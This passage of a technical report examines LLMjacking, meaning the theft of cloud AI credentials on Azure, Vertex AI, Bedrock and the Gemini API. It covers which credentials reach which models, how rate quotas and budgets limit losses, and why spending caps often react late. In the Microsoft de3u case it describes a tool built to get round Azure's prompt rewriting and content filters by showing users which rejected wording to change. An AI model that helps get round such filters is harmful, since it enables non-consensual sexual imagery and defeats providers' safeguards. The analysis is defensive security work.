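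In its amended complaint of February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It alleges that the group systematically stole keys from multiple customers, including businesses in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft says it doesn't know how the group obtained all of the keys, but it notes that people often leave keys in published code and that thieves write programs to search for them.

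According to the complaint, the scheme worked in four steps:

1. A user opened de3u, a program with a simple interface for making images with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and typed a description.
2. De3u sent the request to a reverse proxy, which held a list of Azure OpenAI addresses.
3. The request went on to Azure with a stolen key, the name of a deployment and the address of the resource.
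4. The proxy collected the finished image, saved a copy and returned it to the user.

Every step described here that touches Azure is an ordinary model call, which needs no management permission. The group could make images because its victims had already deployed DALL-E. A key from a company that had deployed only text models would not have let it do so. The keys were enough to produce thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. The users needed no technical skill and never had to handle a key.

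The keys did not let the group switch off Microsoft's filters, so its members looked for ways around them. Microsoft says that de3u tried to stop Azure from rewriting users' prompts, which Azure does by default to make them safer, and that de3u reported when a filter had rejected a prompt. Users could learn from the rejections which wording would get through.

Microsoft was still directing applicants to the registration form on July 21, 2024, days before it discovered the thefts, so the companies whose keys it found in use had presumably all passed its vetting. Microsoft used the form to check each customer's identity and planned use, which could not establish who would be holding the customer's key a year later.

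In the legal filing, Microsoft states that the stolen services were worth more than $5,000, but that figure matches the threshold in the federal hacking law and is not an estimate of the total. Besides the bill, the victims risked losing access to their own models because of what a thief did with them. When Microsoft confirms abuse through its monitoring, it emails the customer, and it may suspend customers who fail to deal with the abuse or whose accounts show severe abuse.

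According to Microsoft, one of the four named defendants ran a version of the reverse proxy built for Google's cloud, using what appeared to be stolen Google keys. A different set of settings determines what such keys can access.

### Switching on models on Vertex AI

Google organizes its cloud into projects, which are roughly equivalent to AWS accounts. Most APIs are off by default in each project, so someone with management permission must switch on the Vertex AI API before anyone can use the project to call a model on Vertex AI.

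Google's own models need no further setup. Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models* states that, by default, anyone with permission to use the platform can use Model Garden, its catalogue of Google and third-party models. The permission for sending prompts is *aiplatform.endpoints.predict*, which Google includes in a ready-made role, Vertex AI User. Customers can restrict the choice of models with an organization policy, but without one, the platform allows them all.

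Suppose an insurance company uses one of Google's cheaper Gemini models to summarize claims. Its software signs in with a service account that has the Vertex AI User role. A thief who copies the account's key can call that model and also the most expensive Gemini model on the platform, even though nobody at the company has ever used it. In the equivalent Azure case, the retailer's key gave access only to GPT-4.1 nano.

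So the switch does very little in projects where somebody uses AI. It protects other projects, but only from thieves who lack management permission. Thieves who have that permission can turn the service on themselves, as intruders did in several of Mandiant's cases.

#### Partner models such as Claude

Google calls outside developers whose models it offers as a managed service "partners". Anthropic and Mistral are two of them. A customer must enable a partner's model in Model Garden before using it, and Google Cloud's *Vertex AI partner models for MaaS*, in a version from September 2025, explains who can do this:

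- The person who enables the model must have a role with the unwieldy name Consumer Procurement Entitlement Manager. Anyone with this role can enable partner models.
- The person or program that calls the model needs the same *predict* permission as for Gemini.
- If the organization restricts which Google services its projects may use, it must permit the procurement API, through which the purchase takes place.

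The thief using the insurance company's service account can call models but can't enable Claude, because the account lacks the procurement role needed to buy it. Claude stays unavailable as long as nobody has enabled it in that project. Unlike on Bedrock, a call alone should not enable a model on Vertex AI.

Once a colleague with the procurement role has enabled Claude, it should be available to everyone in the project, so the service account should be able to call it with the permission it already has. Google lists both roles as requirements for someone who wants to enable a model and then use it, and does not say what happens when two people divide the work. But the procurement role's stated purpose is enabling models, so an application should not need it afterward.

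Customers can weaken this protection by accident. Google's instructions show an administrator how to give the same user both the procurement role and the Vertex AI User role, which is convenient for a developer who wants to try Claude. If an administrator follows the same steps for a service account, anyone who steals its key can both enable and call partner models. Granting the procurement role to one or two people, and only the Vertex AI User role to software, avoids the problem without affecting the application.

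#### Features that start switched off

Google also blocks partner models from using web search and structured outputs by default. Structured outputs are replies in a fixed format that software can read. In projects that belong to an organization, both features stay off until someone allows them through an organization policy, either for all of a partner's models or for just one.

A company that has set no policies gets every model in the catalogue that its users have permission for, but not features such as web search with Claude. This restriction would inconvenience a thief whose buyers want those features, but it does not block ordinary prompts, which would make up most of the bill. Google describes the default restriction only for projects within an organization, so a developer with a standalone project may not have it.

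### The Google API keys that gained access to Gemini

Enabling an API can also change what existing credentials can do. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Leon, Truffle Security, February 2026) showed that this had happened to thousands of keys that were already public.

The finding concerns the Gemini API, which Google offers separately from Vertex AI and lists in its cloud console as the Generative Language API. It does not show that the same keys could call models on Vertex AI. However, both services can run in the same Google Cloud project and bill the same customer.

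Google had told developers for years that its API keys were not secrets. A company that wanted a map on its website would create a key and paste it into the page, where any visitor could read it, because the key's job was to tell Google which project to bill. Google's instructions for its mapping service recommended exactly this. The trouble began when the company used the same project for AI:

1. A developer creates a key for Google Maps and publishes it in a web page. By default, the key is unrestricted, meaning that it works for every API switched on in the project.
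2. Perhaps years later, a colleague switches on the Gemini API in that project to try out an idea.
3. The old key now works for Gemini too. Google sends no warning to the person who created it.
4. A stranger copies the key from the web page and uses Gemini at the company's expense.

Without breaking into any system, the stranger could also read files that the company had uploaded through the Gemini API, or use up the company's quota so that its applications stopped working.

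Leon searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 working keys with this problem in the November 2025 edition. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. One key had been in the source of a Google product's website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The researchers were able to use it to retrieve a list of Gemini models.

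The number probably understates how many keys were exposed, since an archive of web pages would miss those in mobile apps or private websites. It also doesn't show how many had been abused. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) includes three reports from people who said thieves had used their keys, with bills of $10,000, $82,000 and $1 million. These are the victims' own figures. The $82,000 bill built up within 48 hours, or about $28 a minute, which is well within the range of other LLMjacking cases.

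#### Google's response

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on November 21, 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the keys were working as intended. After the researchers sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on December 2. By December 12, it had begun blocking the exposed keys from Gemini and had promised to fix the underlying cause.

The full fix took longer. On May 7, 2026, Google started blocking dormant keys and requiring anyone who created a key in the cloud console to restrict it to at least one API. From June 19, the Gemini API rejected every unrestricted key. This prevented the third step in the sequence above, because a forgotten Maps key no longer gained access to Gemini when a colleague enabled the Gemini API.

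After June 19, Google still accepted keys whose owners had explicitly listed the Gemini API among the permitted services, even if someone had published them. It planned to stop accepting those too by September 2026 and replace them with "auth keys". An auth key is tied to a service account and by default works only with Gemini, so it cannot also be used for maps.

Nobody had stolen permissions or changed the keys, and the colleague who enabled Gemini had no reason to think about keys used for a map. Old credentials can also gain access to models on Azure and Bedrock, but the consequences were worse here because the keys were already public, on Google's advice.

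### The three platforms compared

The table applies to an account or project with a valid payment method, no prior AI setup and no policy that blocks models. A "call-only credential" has broad permission to call models but cannot change settings. The Bedrock row covers commercial regions and the *bedrock-runtime* endpoint.

| Platform | What a call-only credential reaches on day one | What a management credential can add |
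|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Almost every model that Amazon itself sells. Models that need a Marketplace subscription may work for up to 15 minutes. | Marketplace subscriptions, plus the use-case form for Claude |
| Azure OpenAI | Nothing. Once the customer has a resource, its key opens only the models deployed there. | New resources and deployments, for any model the customer is eligible for and has quota to run |
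| Vertex AI | Nothing. Once someone switches on the API, the credential can call Google's own models. | The API itself, and partner models such as Claude if the identity also has the procurement role |

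## Rate quotas: how much a credential can use per minute and per day

Once a thief can call a model, the account's rate quota limits how fast the bill can grow. Providers set quotas in requests per minute (RPM), tokens per minute (TPM) or tokens per day (TPD), and refuse requests above them, usually with error 429.

Each model has a default quota, which the provider publishes, and an applied quota, which is the limit on a particular account. In 2026, some new AWS customers reported an applied quota of zero for a model whose published default was five million tokens a minute.

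The providers' documented limits mostly apply to an account, subscription, project or organization, not to each key. Someone who steals a key therefore shares the quota with the victim's applications, and stealing a second key from the same account doesn't normally raise the limit.

### Bedrock's limits for each model and region

AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* describes up to four limits for each model in each region:

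- tokens per minute for requests that stay in one region
- tokens per minute for cross-region inference, where AWS may process the request in another region
- tokens per day
- requests per minute, for some models only

Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 have no RPM quota, so only the token limits restrict how often a thief can call them.

By default, the daily quota is the per-minute quota multiplied by 1,440, the number of minutes in a day. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a default of 5 million TPM, so its daily quota is 7.2 billion tokens. A thief who used the full 5 million every minute would reach the daily limit only after 24 hours, so the default daily limit adds almost no protection. A lower daily limit gives more protection, and AWS says it may set one for new accounts.

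#### Output tokens can count five times

On some models, Bedrock counts each output token as several tokens of quota. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* gives an example in which each output token counts as five: a request with 1,000 input and 100 output tokens uses 1,500 tokens of quota, but the customer pays for only 1,100.

This reduces what a thief can spend, because output is the expensive part. If *Q* is the quota in tokens per minute and *b* is the number of quota tokens that each output token uses, a minute of pure input costs *Q* times the input price. A minute of pure output costs *Q* ÷ *b* times the output price. The larger result is the ceiling:

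**Most expensive minute = Q × the larger of (input price) and (output price ÷ b)**

Suppose a model has a quota of 5 million TPM and costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. If every token counted once, a thief could in theory spend $25 a minute by generating only output. If each output token counts as five, the maximum is $5 a minute, whatever the mix of input and output.

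#### Bedrock reserves quota before the reply

Bedrock has to accept or refuse a request before it knows how long the reply will be, so it first deducts *max_tokens*, the caller's limit on the reply's length. In another of AWS's examples, a request with 3,000 new input tokens, 1,000 tokens to store for reuse and a *max_tokens* of 32,000 takes 36,000 tokens from the quota at the start. If the reply is 1,000 tokens long and counts at the fivefold rate, the final deduction should be 9,000.

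A program that leaves out *max_tokens* reserves quota for the model's maximum output, which can be 64,000 tokens on some Claude models. With a 1,000-token prompt, each request reserves 65,000 tokens, so a quota of 5 million TPM covers only 76 requests at once. A thief's program that does this could lock out the victim's applications while the bill was still fairly small. The thieves' test script that McCloskey examined, however, limits replies to four tokens, so it uses hardly any quota and is unlikely to cause errors that the victim would notice.

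#### A second set of quotas on bedrock-mantle

Bedrock's newer endpoint, *bedrock-mantle*, has its own quotas, even for models that customers can also call on *bedrock-runtime*. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes separate limits on input and output tokens per minute, with no limit on requests per minute. If an account reaches the output limit mid-reply, Bedrock cuts the reply short.

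A credential that works on both endpoints can use both quotas for the same model. A company that calculates its maximum loss from the *bedrock-runtime* quotas alone may therefore underestimate it.

### Azure's quota pools and automatic tiers

Azure gives each subscription a separate quota for every combination of region, model and deployment type. The deployment type determines where Azure may process requests. Global Standard, for example, lets Azure send them to whichever data center worldwide has the best availability.

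The customer then divides each pool among its deployments. Suppose the retailer with the GPT-4.1 nano chatbot has a pool of 5 million TPM for that model and has assigned 500,000 to the chatbot's deployment. A thief with the resource's API key can use at most 500,000 tokens a minute. If the thief instead has the login of an engineer who can create deployments, they should also be able to use the other 4.5 million and the pools for other models.

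Microsoft used to have two quota levels for pay-as-you-go customers, default and enterprise, with a large gap between them. By early 2026 it had introduced seven: a Free Tier and Tiers 1 to 6. A customer's starting tier depends on how much it already uses the model and on its relationship with Microsoft, such as whether it has an enterprise agreement.

Even Tier 1 allows 10,000 requests and 1 million tokens a minute for GPT-5.4 on Global Standard. The more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro is limited to 160 requests and 160,000 tokens a minute.

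#### How theft could raise the tier

Microsoft automatically moves customers to a higher tier if their use outgrows their current one, taking their payment history into account. This is meant to spare them rate-limit errors and having to request more quota.

However, a thief's traffic also counts as use, so a large theft would push the account up against its limit and meet the condition for an upgrade. Microsoft looks at consumption "trends" over time, so a theft lasting a few hours probably wouldn't lead to an upgrade, but one that went unnoticed for weeks might.

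Customers can turn off automatic upgrades by setting their subscription's upgrade policy to *NoAutoUpgrade*, which Microsoft still labels a preview. Microsoft offers the option because some customers use quotas to control their bills, though it says doing so "isn't the Azure best practice" and recommends its cost-management tools instead. The change goes through Azure's management address, so a plain API key should not be enough to reverse it.

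#### Batch quotas by type of customer

Azure also accepts large files of requests to process later, and limits how many tokens a customer can have queued at once. For GPT-5 on global batch deployments, the limit is 5 billion tokens for enterprise customers and 50 million for customers who pay monthly by credit card. Student and free-trial accounts get no batch quota. A thief with an enterprise customer's credential could therefore queue 100 times as many tokens as a thief with a credit-card customer's credential, provided that the customer has a batch deployment or the thief can create one.

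### Google's shared capacity for Gemini

Google sets no fixed limit on how many tokens a pay-as-you-go customer can use with most Gemini models. Instead, all customers of a model share one pool of computing capacity, and each can use more when the others use less. Google Cloud described this system, called Dynamic Shared Quota, in July 2025. It explained that a 429 error means the shared pool is temporarily full, not that the customer has reached an individual quota.

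Google has since added usage tiers, which determine who gets priority when capacity is short. In June 2026, Google Cloud listed three tiers, the highest for organizations that had spent more than $2,000 in the previous 30 days. It also set a system limit of 30,000 requests per minute for each model in each region. It later added a fourth tier for organizations spending more than $50,000, with five times the tokens per minute of the third, and stopped mentioning the 30,000-request limit.

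An organization can exceed its tier's threshold as long as there is spare capacity. When there isn't, Google slows the traffic above the threshold first.

#### What the thresholds are worth in dollars

The table applies the loss formula to Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's faster, cheaper models. CloudZero, which sells cloud cost-tracking software, lists the model at $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. The calculation assumes that the thief sends only input. Google counts output tokens more heavily toward the quota. If it counts each one as five input tokens for this model, matching the price ratio, the loss is the same for any mix of input and output.

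| Organization's spending in the past 30 days | Priority threshold (TPM) | Cost per minute | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 to $250 | 2 million | $1.50 | $2,160 |
| $250 to $2,000 | 4 million | $3.00 | $4,320 |
| $2,000 to $50,000 | 10 million | $7.50 | $10,800 |
| More than $50,000 | 50 million | $37.50 | $54,000 |

In the top tier, a thief could spend more in one day than some of these customers spend in a month. The introductory price doubles on January 1, 2027, which would raise the last figure to $108,000.

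Sysdig estimated in September 2024 that thieves using Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most capable models, could cost a victim over $100,000 a day. A thief using a cheap model can now cost a large enough customer nearly that much.

The true maximum is higher than the table shows, because the thief can exceed the threshold when Google has spare capacity. Each Gemini model also has a separate threshold, so the thief can get more by using several models at once.

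#### How fast a thief could climb the tiers

Google promotes an organization automatically as its spending rises, and its documentation does not describe any exception for a sudden increase. If Google counted stolen use like any other spending and updated the tier continuously, a thief could start with a customer in the lowest tier and spend up to the threshold:

1. At $1.50 a minute, the bill passes $250 in just under three hours.
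2. At $3 a minute, it passes $2,000 about ten hours later.
3. At $7.50 a minute, it passes $50,000 after another four and a half days.

The account would then reach the highest tier, with 25 times its original threshold, in about five days. It may well take longer if Google updates tiers more slowly or waits for the customer to pay, but a small customer still can't rely on its low tier to limit its losses.

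### Google's fixed quotas for Claude

Unlike with Gemini, Google gives each customer a fixed quota for Claude. According to Google Cloud's *Quotas for Anthropic Claude models*, Claude models launched after May 26, 2026 share a quota with other models in the same family, such as Opus or Sonnet. A thief who calls several such versions of Opus through the global endpoint therefore uses up a single quota, whereas switching to another Gemini model gives the thief a new quota.

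Because model versions share a quota, a company that already has a large quota for Opus can use the next version without requesting more. So can anyone with the company's credential, once someone has enabled that version.

Google's published defaults for older Claude models were low by current standards. The default for Claude 3 Opus was 20 requests and 105,000 tokens per minute in the one region where Google offered it. For Claude 3 Haiku, a much cheaper model, it was up to 245 requests and 600,000 tokens per minute. Google warns that the maximum may vary by account and that it sometimes restricts access altogether.

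### When the applied quota is far below the default

AWS accounts do not all get the published Bedrock quotas. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock* says that an account's default quotas may change because of "regional factors, payment history, fraudulent usage" or an approved request for an increase. It does not say how much each factor matters or what quotas a new account should expect.

*New account stuck at 0 TPM/RPM for all Bedrock models* (2026), a customer's thread on AWS re:Post from March, describes an attempt to use Claude Haiku 4.5 from a new account. AWS's console showed default quotas of 10,000 requests per minute and 5 million tokens per minute, but the applied quota for both was zero. Even the prompt "Say Hello" returned an error about too many tokens per day.

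An AWS employee replied that the customer might have run into "anomaly prevention", and that quotas protect both customers and AWS, for example from an accidental huge bill. AWS later closed the customer's support cases and advised building up more account history, over at least one billing cycle, before asking again. The customer objected that they had asked only for the published default, not an increase.

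Another re:Post thread, *All Bedrock model quotas stuck at 0 tokens/day*, describes the same problem with Amazon's own Nova models as well as Claude. The console marked the daily quotas "Not adjustable". Ziva, a Bedrock customer, had some quota, but wrote in May 2026 that its limit was 1,000 to 2,000 times lower than the default. If the default was 10,000 requests a minute, as it was for Haiku 4.5, Ziva could send only five to ten.

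#### Zero quota for Claude on new Google projects

Google's customers have reported something similar, but mainly for Claude. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5 quota stuck at 0 on all regions*, a customer who had recently upgraded from a free trial had enabled the model, but the quota was zero in every region they tried. The console would only accept values in the range "0 to 0".

Google's automatic checks appear to look for a history of use. *Vertex AI Quota Increase Blocked (Service Usage History Error)* is from a customer who was paying with startup credits and suspected that the system required a record of cash payments. In *Anthropic Claude quotas stuck at 0*, another customer had tried to build a history by using Gemini but still got the reason code NOT_ENOUGH_USAGE_HISTORY.

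These posts show that zero quotas exist but not how common they are, since customers whose quotas work have no reason to post. The posts also come from people who wanted access, and providers mostly keep their reasons for refusing a particular account private.

A zero quota blocks a thief just as a disabled model does. Someone who stole an identity with Google's procurement role could enable Claude in a new project but still be unable to send it a prompt. A zero quota is a stronger obstacle than Anthropic's use-case form on Bedrock, which a thief can get past by entering a company's website.

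### Why an established customer's key is worth more

Low starting quotas work best against someone who opens a new cloud account with a stolen credit card or a false identity and plans never to pay. An account with a quota of zero is useless to that person, and building a payment history to get a higher quota takes time and money, though honest new customers have to wait too.

A thief who steals a credential from an established customer avoids the problem, because the thief gets whatever quota the customer has earned by paying its bills for years. Muncaster reports that Mandiant expects the trade in stolen access to let thieves "rapidly siphon enterprise quotas".

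An established customer's account can be valuable to an intruder even if the customer has never used AI. Where the intruders Mandiant investigated switched on model services for the first time, the victim's general history as a customer may have been enough to give those services a usable quota, although Mandiant did not establish this.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had a key of this kind stolen in March 2026. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the thieves used $600,000 worth of model access and that nobody noticed for weeks. METR did not have to pay the bill because it was not being charged for tokens. The theft may not have involved one of the three platforms compared here, but it shows how much a trusted customer's key can be worth.

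A loss of $600,000 over three weeks averages about $20 a minute, less than a third of the $69 a minute in Mandiant's worst daily figure. The loss was large mainly because it lasted so long. METR normally runs models heavily, so a moderate increase may have been harder to spot there than at a company with one small chatbot.

### Half a million calls in under eight hours

One of Mandiant's cases allows a rough estimate of how much a lower quota could have helped. Jet Night, the resale service with the $60 unlimited plan, made more than 500,000 calls on a victim's account in less than eight hours. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) and *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026), which both cover the Google Cloud report, link those calls to the victim that Jet Night left with nearly $1 million in token costs.

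Jet Night averaged about 1,040 calls a minute over eight hours, roughly a tenth of the default 10,000 RPM for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Bedrock or for GPT-5.4 in Azure's Tier 1. An account with either quota could have handled the whole attack without reaching its request limit.

If the account had been limited to 50 RPM, Jet Night could have made at most 24,000 calls in the same time, about 5% of the actual number. This comparison is only illustrative because Google does not name the models involved, according to Duggan, and the victim's own applications might have needed more than 50 calls a minute.

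#### Whether the bill would also have fallen by 95%

The effect on the bill is less certain, partly because it is unclear how much of the $1 million came from those eight hours. If all of it did, each call cost about $2. At Azure's price for GPT-6 Astra, $2 buys 200,000 input tokens or 40,000 output tokens. That is a lot for an average request, but not impossible, because coding agents send very long requests.

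Other evidence suggests that the bill covers a longer period. Mandiant described its worst daily charges as "exceeding $100,000", which would be an odd description if one victim had lost nearly ten times that in a single working day. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that resale services can make tens of millions of calls a day and run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, or roughly a cent per call. At that rate, 500,000 calls would cost only $5,000.

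A limit on the number of requests also does not limit their size. A thief restricted to 50 calls a minute could sell access to customers with long documents or large coding tasks, where each call costs much more. A token quota would limit spending better. With a quota of 100,000 tokens per minute, a thief using GPT-6 Astra could spend at most $5 a minute, or $2,400 in eight hours, even if every token were output.

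#### Attacks that are too slow or too widely spread

The sexual role-play service on Permiso's honeypot made more than 75,000 successful calls in two days, an average of about 26 a minute. A limit of 50 requests per minute would have had little effect except in busy periods. A quota low enough to stop the service would also have stopped many ordinary applications.

The attacker in CrowdStrike's case sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. A quota of 10,000 requests per minute would have let through at most about 20,000 of them.

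Resale services can also spread their traffic across many victims. A service making 10 million requests a day needs about 7,000 a minute, which it could get from 140 stolen accounts limited to 50 requests per minute each. The quotas would still limit each victim's loss, but the service could continue as long as it had enough keys. Unit 42 has seen resellers add exposed credentials to their pools within minutes.

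Mandiant described "burn and rotate" attackers who kept replacing their service accounts, which Duggan says they did to get around rate limits. It's not obvious why this would work against the quotas above, since a new service account in the same project shares the project's quota. Replacing accounts could get around per-identity limits the victim had set in its own software, or just make the attackers harder to remove.

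Where each project has its own quota, creating new projects is a more plausible way to get more. Duggan describes a separate theft in which attackers linked their own cloud projects to victims' billing accounts and ran a model at the victims' expense. A new project may start with no quota for Claude, but Gemini has no fixed quota.

### Thieves who ask for more quota

A thief who reaches the limit can ask the provider to raise it. AWS warns that intruders sometimes request increases to Bedrock quotas, such as the number of on-demand requests per minute. The request goes through a separate AWS service, Service Quotas, so a credential that can only call models should not be able to make it. CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, records the request as *RequestServiceQuotaIncrease*. A company that rarely changes its quotas could set an alert for that event.

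The providers do not grant every request for a higher quota. AWS gives priority to customers who are using up their existing quota and may refuse the others. For *bedrock-mantle*, it asks for recent usage figures and decides whether they justify an increase. Microsoft also gives priority to customers who actively use their quota.

These rules make sense for allocating scarce capacity, but they are poor at detecting theft. A thief who has been running a victim's account at full speed has the usage record that the providers want to see. To catch this, a reviewer would need to notice that the use was unusual for that customer. Neither company's published criteria mention such a check, although AWS says that fraud can affect an account's quotas.

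When a customer asks for more tokens per minute on Bedrock, AWS's support team contacts the customer to offer increases to the related quotas too. If a thief made the request with a stolen credential, that message could alert the account's real owner, unless the thief controls the contact address or the owner assumes a colleague made the request.

Most customers who reported zero quotas for Claude on Google's platform received an automated refusal. *Anthropic Claude quota stuck at 0* reports that it came within seconds. A reply in another thread advised opening a support ticket to get a manual review, which someone using a stolen credential might be reluctant to do.

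### Customers who want less quota

Google's report on LLMjacking recommends setting quotas for individual models, according to Sugue. This is easier to do on some platforms than on others.

Azure makes this fairly simple, because the customer sets a limit for each deployment. The retailer could lower its chatbot's limit from 500,000 TPM to 50,000 if that covered its busiest minute, and anyone who stole the API key could then use only a tenth as many tokens per minute. A thief who could manage deployments could raise the limit again.

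Google Cloud tells customers to change fixed quotas by selecting "Edit quota" in the console and entering a new value. This should let a company that rarely uses Claude request a lower limit. It cannot do this with Gemini's usage tiers, because they set priorities rather than maximums.

Bedrock appears to be the least flexible. Ziva, which wanted more quota, found that AWS's quota tool accepted only values at or above the default, even though Ziva's applied quota was far lower. The same rule would prevent a cautious customer from choosing a quota below the default. A company that needs 50 RPM could end up with 10,000 because that is the default and its account is in good standing.

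Such a company could limit requests in its own software before they reach Bedrock. That would limit a runaway program, but not someone who had copied the AWS key, because they could send requests straight to AWS.

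## Spending limits: why a budget often does not stop the bill

A company that cannot lower its rate quota might try to limit its monthly bill instead. All three platforms offer budgets, but a budget is usually only a budget alert, which sends an email when spending passes a set amount while the models keep running. A spending cap stops further use. Most caps date from 2026, and customers have to switch most of them on.

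Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had a budget of A$10 on Google Cloud and woke up to a bill of A$25,672.86, about US$18,400. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that Google had already charged A$10,000 to Davies's credit card by the time the alert arrived. Another A$15,000 went through while Davies was talking to Google's support staff. An attacker had found an application that Davies had published months earlier, which forwarded any request to Gemini using Davies's API key. Google appears to have waived the charge afterward.

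### How usage becomes a budget alert

A budget can react only after the platform has turned tokens into money, which takes five steps:

1. **Metering.** The model service counts the tokens in each request.
2. **Aggregation.** The billing system collects these counts from every region and service and adds them up for each account or project.
3. **Pricing.** It applies the customer's prices, discounts and credits.
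4. **Comparison.** The budget tool compares the total with the customer's figure, often on a fixed schedule.
5. **Action.** The tool sends an email or, if the customer has arranged it, blocks something.

Rate quotas count tokens instead of dollars, so they can refuse a request within the same minute. Budgets are much slower because they depend on delayed cost data. AWS updates budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. Google says actual costs usually appear within a day but sometimes take longer. As of 2025, Microsoft said Azure cost data took 8 to 24 hours to arrive and compared it with budgets every 24 hours, so an alert could come two days late.

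Suppose a thief spends $1,000 an hour on an account with a monthly budget of $500 and no other spending that month. The thief reaches the budget after half an hour. By the time the platform reacts, the bill is $500 plus $1,000 for each hour of delay.

| Type of limit | Delay | Bill when it reacts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API project cap | About 10 minutes | $667 | New requests stop |
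| AWS Budgets | Up to 12 hours | Up to $12,500 | An email, plus any action the customer has set up |
| Google Cloud budget, alerts only | About 24 hours | $24,500 | An email |
| Azure budget | Up to 48 hours | Up to $48,500 | An email, plus any action the customer has set up |

The AWS figure assumes each update includes the latest usage. AWS promises only that its billing data refreshes at least once a day, and a full day's delay would bring the bill to $24,500. At $100,000 a day, the rate Mandiant reported in its worst cases, 12 hours would cost $50,000 and ten minutes about $700.

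With an alert, the bill also keeps growing until somebody reads the email and finds the stolen credential. AWS sends an alert about actual spending only the first time the total reaches the threshold in each budget period, so if a company's normal use passes the threshold on the 20th, a theft on the 25th does not trigger another alert. AWS can also send alerts based on forecast spending, but it needs about five weeks of usage data first, so new accounts do not get them.

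Late billing data can also make a theft appear to continue after it has stopped. Tom's Hardware mentions a customer in Japan who reported that a $44,000 bill grew to $128,000 after they paused the API. Some of that increase may have been earlier usage that Google had not yet priced.

### Attaching an automatic response to a budget

AWS lets customers attach automatic responses, called budget actions, to a budget. An action can add a permission policy to chosen users, apply a service control policy to an account, or stop certain virtual machines and databases. The customer must choose the action and give AWS Budgets permission to carry it out.

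AWS's example policy prevents users from creating more resources. It would not stop a thief who only sends prompts with a stolen Bedrock key, because calling a model does not create a resource. The policy would have to deny model calls, and it would have to cover more than the user whose key leaked, in case the thief had already created another user. Even with such a policy, the action depends on the same late data, so in the example above it might not start until the bill had reached $12,500.

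Azure budgets can start a program the customer has written, such as one that deletes a deployment or switches off key access. Switching off key access could add to the delay, since old keys can keep working for several hours.

On Google Cloud, the long-standing way to stop spending at a budget limit was to disable billing for the whole project. The budget sends a message to a small program, which disconnects the project from its billing account. This stops the models along with every other paid service in the project, and Google has warned that disabling billing can permanently delete resources. *Next-gen FinOps for the AI era* (McMullin and Gupta, 2026), which announced a private preview of Google's replacement, said that many large companies had to build their own controls that relied on "destructive actions" such as disconnecting forms of payment.

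### The caps now available

The table lists the main caps and what a customer must do to raise them. The first two apply only to the Gemini API, while the Google Cloud cap also covers Vertex AI under its new name.

| Cap | Date | Default | Raising or removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API tier cap | Announced March 2026 | $250, $2,000 or at least $20,000 a month, depending on the tier | Google raises it automatically; customers can also request more |
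| Gemini API project cap | March 2026 | None | A project editor, owner or administrator can change it |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Public preview July 2026, general release by November | None | Anyone with the right billing permission can lift it |
| AWS project spend limit | August 2026, limited release | None; the lowest permitted limit is $20 or more | A project owner can raise it at once |
| Azure spending limit | Before 2025 | The subscription's free credit | The customer can remove it but cannot choose another amount |

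The Azure limit is on by default, but only for free accounts and subscriptions that come with a monthly credit. When the credit runs out, Microsoft disables the subscription's services for the rest of the billing period. Pay-as-you-go and enterprise customers cannot use it, so it protects the accounts least valuable to a thief.

Those customers can still set a rate limit on each deployment, but even a modest limit allows a large monthly bill. A thief who used GPT-6 Astra to generate 50,000 output tokens a minute for 30 days would cost the victim $108,000.

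#### Google Cloud's spend caps

A Google Cloud cap covers one service in one project. Suppose the insurance company that uses Gemini to summarize claims sets a $500 cap on the Agent Platform. When estimated spending passes the cap, Google pauses new model requests in that project but leaves the company's website and databases running. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, says that caps on AI services take effect within minutes. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that Google can act this quickly because it estimates costs at list price, before applying discounts and credits. Requests already in progress still finish, and the customer pays for any spending above the cap.

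The cap resets on the first of each month, which helps a customer who has had a busy month but also lets a thief spend another $500 if the company has not found the stolen key by then. During the public preview, the block stayed in place until someone lifted it. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) lists automatic resets among the features of the general release.

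Lifting the cap by hand is riskier because it then stays off for the rest of the month unless the customer also raises the amount. An employee who thinks ordinary traffic caused the block could click "Lift spend cap" and leave the thief with no spending limit until the next month.

A cap on one project also does not limit spending by other projects on the same bill. In the theft that Duggan described, attackers linked their own projects to victims' billing accounts, so a cap on a victim's project would not have limited the attackers' spending. Google does not offer these caps to customers who buy through resellers. It also does not say whether the cost of partner models such as Claude counts toward an Agent Platform cap, so a company that relies on such a cap should check in advance.

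#### AWS's project spend limits

AWS introduced spend limits as part of a new sign-up option, which ConductAtlas (2026) dates to August 17, 2026. Only some customers can use it so far. A project owner sets a monthly amount, and when spending reaches that amount, AWS pauses the project and stops everything in it. If the owner does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

AWS describes the limit as "the most you'll pay per month", a stronger promise than Google's. Its reference to "usage that was not charged" suggests that AWS absorbs at least some spending above the limit while a project is paused. AWS does not say how quickly the limit takes effect.

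The limit cannot be lower than AWS's estimate of what the project is likely to spend. If activity was high the previous month, that level becomes the minimum. A company that had $10,000 stolen in May might therefore be unable to set a much lower limit in June.

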